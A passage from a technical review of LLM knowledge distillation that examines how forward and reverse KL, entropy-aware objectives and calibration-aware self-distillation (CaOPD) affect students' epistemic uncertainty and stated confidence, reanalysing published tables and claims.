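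Epistemic uncertainty = H(average of the models) − average of H(each model)

Suppose one model gives Paris a probability of 0.99 and Lyon 0.01, and another gives the reverse. Their average is evenly split and has an entropy of 0.693 nats, while each model has an entropy of 0.056. The difference, 0.637 nats, is the epistemic uncertainty. If both models instead split evenly between two acceptable wordings, the average still has an entropy of 0.693 nats, but so does each model, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero.

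*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) argues that reverse KL produces overconfident students because it collapses the variation that a group of students would need to represent what their teacher doesn't know.

To test their method, they added random noise to the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and treated the disagreement between the noisy copies as the model's true epistemic uncertainty. They then trained groups of 3-billion-parameter students to estimate this uncertainty on grade-school arithmetic. The estimate is the students' disagreement with each other plus the distance between their average and the teacher. In the table, the rank correlation measures how well the estimates order the tokens from least to most uncertain.

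| Training of the students | Error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.878 |
| GKD | 0.311 | 0.898 |
| MiniLLM | 0.303 | 0.899 |
| Forward KL, noisy starting weights | 0.317 | 0.916 |
| Forward KL, noisy starting weights, separate data | 0.314 | 0.918 |
| Forward KL, separate data | 0.204 | 0.917 |

Reverse KL is probably not the main problem, because two of the three forward-KL groups had slightly higher errors than MiniLLM. The third, which did not have noisy starting weights, had much lower errors. Its separate training data can't fully explain this, since another group also had separate data. The GKD students trained with the Jensen–Shannon divergence at β = 0.5, so their results provide little evidence about reverse KL.

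The rank correlations favour forward KL by about 0.02. But the forward-KL students trained on the teacher's text, the MiniLLM students on text they generated themselves, and the GKD students on a mixture of the two, so the students differ in training text as well as divergence.

Park and colleagues also used the students to detect wrong answers by the teacher. A wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one 78.4% of the time with trained students and 78.5% of the time with untrained students. Training did improve the calibration of the resulting error probabilities, with an ECE of 0.058 compared with 0.076. Both results concern the teacher's mistakes, and a student that helps to detect those may still fail to detect its own.

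### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

Two adjusted objectives from 2026 try to keep reverse KL's precision without its loss of variety. Jin and colleagues' Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation chooses the loss token by token:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher computes its next-token distribution at every position, and the developer's code computes the entropy of each one.
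3. Where the teacher's entropy is at or below a threshold τ, the student trains with reverse KL alone.
4. Where it is above the threshold, the loss adds forward KL.

As a formula:

L_t = KL(Q_t‖P_t) + [H(P_t) > τ] · KL(P_t‖Q_t)

where the square bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In the three-token example, the narrow student gives token B almost no probability, and reverse KL is slow to raise it. If the teacher's entropy of 0.74 is above the threshold, forward KL is added, which makes the push towards B nearly twelve times as strong. Where the teacher is nearly certain, the loss is still reverse KL alone, so the student still learns to avoid tokens the teacher rejects.

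Jin and colleagues tested the method on mathematics. Students trained with it kept more entropy than students trained with reverse KL alone, and were more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. They did not test factual hallucination.

The rule can preserve the teacher's uncertainty about a fact. If the teacher splits its probability between 1871 and 1873 for a painting's date, forward KL keeps both dates in the student's distribution. The rule can't help when the teacher gives the correct answer a high probability and the student doesn't. The teacher's entropy for each painter's birthplace is 0.056 nats, which would fall below any useful threshold, so the student trains with reverse KL and gives Paris a probability of 0.86, as before. In Tang and Yang's table experiment, where the teacher also had little uncertainty about the facts, the student learned only slightly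 more of them with this method than with reverse KL alone.

### Removing reverse KL's reward for certainty

Luong and colleagues start from a different weakness. In their split of reverse KL, the mismatch among the tokens other than the main one is multiplied by 1 − q, where q is the student's probability for the main token. This factor rewards the student for raising q, and once the student is confident, the loss does little to correct its other probabilities. At q = 0.95, the mismatch among the other tokens counts for a twentieth of its full value.

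Diversity-Aware Reverse KL stops the other tokens from pushing the main token's logit upwards and gives more weight to the comparison among those tokens. q then depends only on the comparison between the main token and the rest. In the earlier example, where ordinary reverse KL raised q to 0.80, the best value of q is now 0.6, the same as the teacher's.

Luong and colleagues report that the adjusted objective performed better than both forward and reverse KL and better balanced agreement with the teacher against variety. They also did not test factual hallucination.

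The correction addresses one source of overconfidence, the student's poor modelling of the alternatives. It makes no difference in the painter example, where Paris and Lyon hold practically all the probability. With only one alternative to Paris, there can be no mismatch among alternatives, so the adjusted objective is the same as ordinary reverse KL and the student still gives Paris a probability of 0.86.

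## Stated confidence when the teacher has extra information

Most readers see only the text a student writes, not its token probabilities. That text may include a stated confidence, such as "Confidence: 0.85". Distillation trains the confidence tokens along with the rest of the answer, so the student learns to write the confidence its teacher would write. The clearest evidence comes from self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student that receives extra material. The two models have the same capacity, so they differ mainly in the information available to them.

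### A teacher that has seen the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, the student answers a question x, and the same model then scores that answer with extra material z in its prompt. *DemoPSD* (2026) writes the usual objective as

L = E_x E_{y∼Q} Σ_t KL( Q(· | x, y_<t) ‖ Q̄(· | x, z, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the answer so far and Q̄ is the model with its weights held fixed for the update. Without that restriction, training could also reduce the loss by moving the teacher towards the student, so that it ignored z.

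Methods differ mainly in what z contains. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), z can be a verified chain of reasoning. In SDFT, Shenfeld and colleagues use a demonstration of a good response and ask the teacher to answer in its own words. In SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), z can contain feedback on the task or one of the student's successful attempts.

The extra information can greatly improve the teacher's accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, where a model must choose the right software tool for a request. The model solved 42% of the tasks alone, as the student, and 100% with a demonstration, as the teacher. They read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found all 50 valid. High confidence from the teacher is therefore well founded on every task, including the 58% that the student fails.

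### Why the teacher's confidence is the wrong target

The student answers question x correctly with probability μ(x), and the teacher, which also sees z, does so with probability μ_T(x, z). A calibrated student would state μ(x) as its confidence. Zhang and colleagues prove three propositions to explain why distillation teaches the student to state a different value.

The background section mentioned one of them: if z carries information about whether the answer will be right, no function g of the question alone can equal the teacher's success rate. The smallest possible error is

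min_g E[(μ_T(X, Z) − g(X))²] = E[Var(μ_T(X, Z) | X)] > 0

Suppose half the hints for a question raise the teacher's success rate to 0.9, and the other half are misleading and lower it to 0.3. The best estimate of the success rate from the question alone is 0.6, which is off by 0.3 in either case, giving a squared error of 0.09.

A student that learned this best guess would be perfectly calibrated if the teacher's success rate, averaged over the hints, equaled the student's, as the proof assumes. That assumption fails when developers choose material that helps the teacher. In Shenfeld and colleagues' tool-use test, the teacher's success rate was always 1, so the student could easily predict it but would be wrong to state it as its own confidence.

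A proposition about selection covers this case. If the chosen material never lowers the expected success rate and sometimes raises it, then

E[μ_T(X, Z) − μ(X)] > 0

With only the good hints, the teacher succeeds 90% of the time, and a student that copies its confidence overstates its own success rate by 30 percentage points. The inequality follows almost immediately from the assumption that the extra information helps. To predict what a student will write, we must also assume that the teacher states its success rate accurately and that the student copies the stated rate.

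The remaining proposition concerns the entropy of the answers A:

H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X)

Here I is the mutual information, the average amount by which z reduces the uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the teacher is given a note naming each painter's birthplace. Pooled over the 70 Parisians and 30 painters from Lyon, its answers have an entropy of 0.614 nats. The notes account for 0.558 of this, and the remaining 0.056 is the entropy of its answer for each painter. The 0.558 is also the forward KL that the student in the theory section could not remove, because it measures the information in the notes, which the student lacks.

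Zhang and colleagues conclude that reverse KL forces the student to be artificially certain, but they prove only that the teacher is certain. In the painter example, reverse KL left the student far less certain than the teacher, and with an even split the student kept all of the warranted uncertainty.

Forward KL preserves the student's warranted uncertainty about the city because the teacher names different cities for different painters, but it doesn't carry that uncertainty over to the confidence the student states. If the teacher writes "Confidence: 1.0" after every answer, the student learns to write the same under either divergence, because the teacher's stated confidence never varies. A forward-KL student could give Paris a probability of 0.696 and still state a confidence of 1.0.

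### Overconfidence before and after distillation

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B Instruct with SDFT and SDPO on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on ToolAlpaca. They prompted each model to end its answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. The table shows the overconfidence gap (average stated confidence minus accuracy) in percentage points.

| Model and test | Before distillation | After SDFT | After SDPO |
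|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 58.7 | 48.1 | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 32.4 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, science | 49.3 | 43.0 | 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.5 |

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight comparisons, although the paper says that distillation widens it. Stated confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose more. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SDFT raised average confidence from 0.897 to 0.972 and accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1%. The results fit the claim that overconfidence persists through distillation better than the claim that distillation makes it worse.

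The gap between stated confidence and accuracy did widen when the test came from a different domain than the training data, where accuracy barely rose or fell. After training on tool use, Olmo's stated confidence on science questions rose from 0.831 to 0.903 while its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%, so the gap grew by about 8 points. In the other three cross-domain tests of SDFT, the gap grew by less than one point.

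The gap can also narrow without making the stated confidence more useful. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as failures. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, this rate fell from 39.6% to 8.5% after SDFT because the student stated nearly the same confidence for everything. On science questions, however, it rose from 30.7% to 38.7%.

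The experiments don't show that the teacher's extra information caused the overconfidence. The base models were already badly overconfident. Zhang and colleagues also trained both models with GRPO, which has no informed teacher, and calibration error was higher with GRPO than with SDPO in three of four comparisons.

The prompts suggest a simpler cause as well. In the SDFT prompt printed in the paper, the demonstration shown to the teacher ends with a confidence of 1.0. The teacher may write 1.0 partly because it is copying this example, in which case the student would learn a number that the developer supplied.

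The choice of divergence may also contribute. Zhang and colleagues' SDPO runs with Olmo closely resemble the self-distillation runs in which Zucchet and Linderman saw entropy collapse under reverse KL. Both used chemistry questions from the same collection, a slowly updated teacher and a loss over the top 100 tokens. In Zucchet and Linderman's longer runs on arithmetic, forward KL was the only divergence they tried that left the student with more entropy than it started with. Neither group measured whether a collapse in token entropy raises the student's stated confidence.

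It is unclear whether SDFT uses forward or reverse KL. Zhang and colleagues describe it as reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues report in their SDFT paper that forward KL worked best in practice, and Zucchet and Linderman found forward KL in the code. If Zhang and colleagues' SDFT runs also used forward KL, the students became more confident under forward KL as well.

### Doubt in the student's reasoning

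A model can also express doubt while it works, with words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps". In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a correct solution a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model saw and counted how often ten such words appeared in its answers to 100 mathematics problems.

| What the model saw | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
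|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Its own rewritten solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop comes from shorter answers, but the informed model also expressed doubt less often, about 5 times per thousand tokens, down from about 14.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers, written either without help or with the full solution in view. The model originally scored 54.8% on AIME 2024. It scored 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and 20.2% after training on the aided ones. The aided answers were also about a sixth as long, so this comparison can't separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of showing less working. On-policy self-distillation with the full solution cut the AIME score by about 40%,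 and the drop was smaller when the teacher was given only the final write-up.

In chemistry, by contrast, SDPO shortened answers while improving scores. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. A confident style does little harm if the test resembles the training questions, but on unfamiliar problems the student needs to notice when an approach is failing. Their tests measure accuracy in mathematics, not false statements, but a student that has stopped writing "wait" gives readers fewer signs that something may be wrong.

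### Training on the student's own success rate

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, CaOPD (calibration-aware on-policy distillation), keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer but replaces the confidence. For one chemistry question, it might work as follows:

1. The student answers the question eight times, and a checker marks three answers right. The measured success rate is 3/8, or 0.375.
2. The student writes the answer it will train on, which ends with "Confidence: 0.95".
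3. The developer's code changes 0.95 to 0.375, and makes the same change to the demonstration in the teacher's prompt, which had stated 1.0.
4. Both models score the edited answer, and the student trains on the reverse KL at every token.

The tokens before the confidence are unchanged, so the student still learns from them with a teacher that has seen the solution. At the confidence, the teacher gives 0.375 a high probability because that is the number in its example, and the student learns to write it. The developer repeats the measurement during training, so the target rises as the student improves.

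Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 0.375, the standard error is 0.17, although such errors partly cancel over many similar questions. With one attempt, the target could only be 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues tested between 1 and 32 attempts and found that four or fewer left the student overconfident, while more than eight added little. CaOPD reuses the several attempts that SDPO already generates per question, but SDFT needs eight extra ones. Once trained, the student states its confidence in a single pass.

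CaOPD uses the same target for every answer to a given question. For the chemistry question, the target is 0.375 whether the student trains on one of its right answers or one of its wrong ones. CaOPD therefore teaches the student which questions it tends to fail, but does not directly train it to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same question.

It also requires a way to check answers. When answers can't be checked, Zhang and colleagues count how many of the student's attempts agree with an answer from the informed teacher. If the student gives the same wrong answer eight times and the teacher is right, the student's confidence target is 0. Using agreement among the student's own answers would have set the target to 1. Calibration was only slightly worse with this substitute.

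The table shows how CaOPD changed the expected calibration error (ECE), and the gap that remained. A negative gap means the student was underconfident on average.

| Model and test | SDFT: ECE | With CaOPD: ECE | With CaOPD: gap | SDPO: ECE | With CaOPD: ECE | With CaOPD: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.486 | 0.266 | −11.8 | 0.157 | 0.141 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.321 | 0.228 | −0.7 | 0.298 | 0.133 | −5.7 |
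| Olmo 3 7B, science | 0.429 | 0.176 | 8.1 | 0.286 | 0.241 | 22.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 0.304 | 0.177 | 17.0 | 0.314 | 0.180 | 11.0 |

ECE fell in all eight comparisons, and accuracy never dropped by more than 0.4 points. Two reinforcement-learning methods that directly reward calibration reached a similar ECE on science questions but were less accurate, scoring 65.8% and 61.6% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 80.3% for CaOPD on top of SDPO.

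In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the text of Proverbs 18:24. Students trained with SDFT and with CaOPD both choose the right function but fill in a Bible version and a language that the user never specified, which counts as an error. The stated confidence is 1.00 for the SDFT student and 0.10 for the CaOPD student. CaOPD did not prevent the error, but a program could use the low confidence to catch it and ask the user.

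### Where the correction overshoots

The average gap can make calibration look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues single out the −0.7 for Qwen3-8B on tool use as exceptionally well aligned, but the ECE in the same run is 0.228. The student was far too confident on some answers and not confident enough on others, and the two errors nearly cancelled in the average.

In other runs the student became clearly underconfident. On science questions after SDFT with CaOPD, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 0.382 and got 50.0% right. Olmo was even more underconfident after training on science and then tool use, with a confidence of 0.427 and an accuracy of 67.6%. Its ECE was 0.285, barely below the 0.294 of plain SDFT, and its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, was worse (0.331 against 0.294). The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stated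 about 0.3 and got about 58% right. It was therefore underconfident by about 28 points, though Zhang and colleagues call its stated confidence a faithful reflection of its limits.

An underconfident student makes fewer confident false statements, but a program that withholds answers below a threshold will also discard many correct ones.

The correction transfers only partly to new kinds of questions. Qwen3-8B trained with CaOPD on tool use had an ECE of 0.358 on science questions, much lower than the 0.599 of plain SDFT. But it was no better than the SDFT student at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. When trained on science and tested on tool use, it stated 0.954 confidence and got 64.7% right, hardly better than before any training. These results only weakly support Zhang and colleagues' description of CaOPD as teaching a general skill of self-assessment.

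### From an informed copy to a larger teacher

A larger teacher's extra knowledge is in its weights, but the selection argument still applies whenever the teacher succeeds more often than the student. Copying the confidence of a perfectly calibrated teacher would then make the student overconfident by the difference in their accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the science questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfectly calibrated on average, with a stated confidence of 0.838 and an accuracy of 83.8%. Qwen3-8B got only 49.1% right after SDFT, and a student with that accuracy that copied Opus's confidence would be overconfident by about 35 points.

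The problem may be milder with a larger teacher than with one that has seen the solution. Some questions are still hard for a larger teacher, and it may state lower confidence on them. If the same questions are hard for the student, copying the teacher would at least lower the student's confidence where it is more likely to fail. A teacher that has seen the correct answer has no basis for stating lower confidence on harder questions. However, using a larger teacher also introduces a capacity gap, which self-distillation avoids because the teacher and student are the same model.

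Zhang and colleagues tested CaOPD only in self-distillation. With a larger teacher that sees only the question, developers could still measure the student's success rate, because this involves only the student and a checker. They couldn't edit the teacher's prompt in the same way, because it contains no demonstration, and the teacher would keep assigning high probability to its own confidence. A developer could instead train the student on the confidence tokens as ordinary text, with the measured success rate as the hard label, and use the teacher's probabilities for all other tokens.

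Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, review the related problem of agents, which act over many steps and call tools. Suppose an estimator R̂ predicts from an agent's history so far whether it will finish its task, and suppose it is calibrated on the teacher's histories. They define the calibration-transfer gap as its worst error on the student's histories:

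Δ = sup_c | E_student[Y | R̂ = c] − c |

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise. If a teacher recovers from a certain kind of failed tool call 90% of the time and the student only 50%, an estimator that still reports 0.9 is off by 0.4. The student may also get into situations that the teacher never reached, where nothing guarantees that the estimator is calibrated at all. On-policy distillation trains the student in the situations it creates for itself, which might narrow the gap, but Lin and colleagues found no test of this. Their core collection of 120 papers contained no study that measured how well predicted success matched actual success on tasks carried out by a distilled student, and they conclude that the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents is largely untested.
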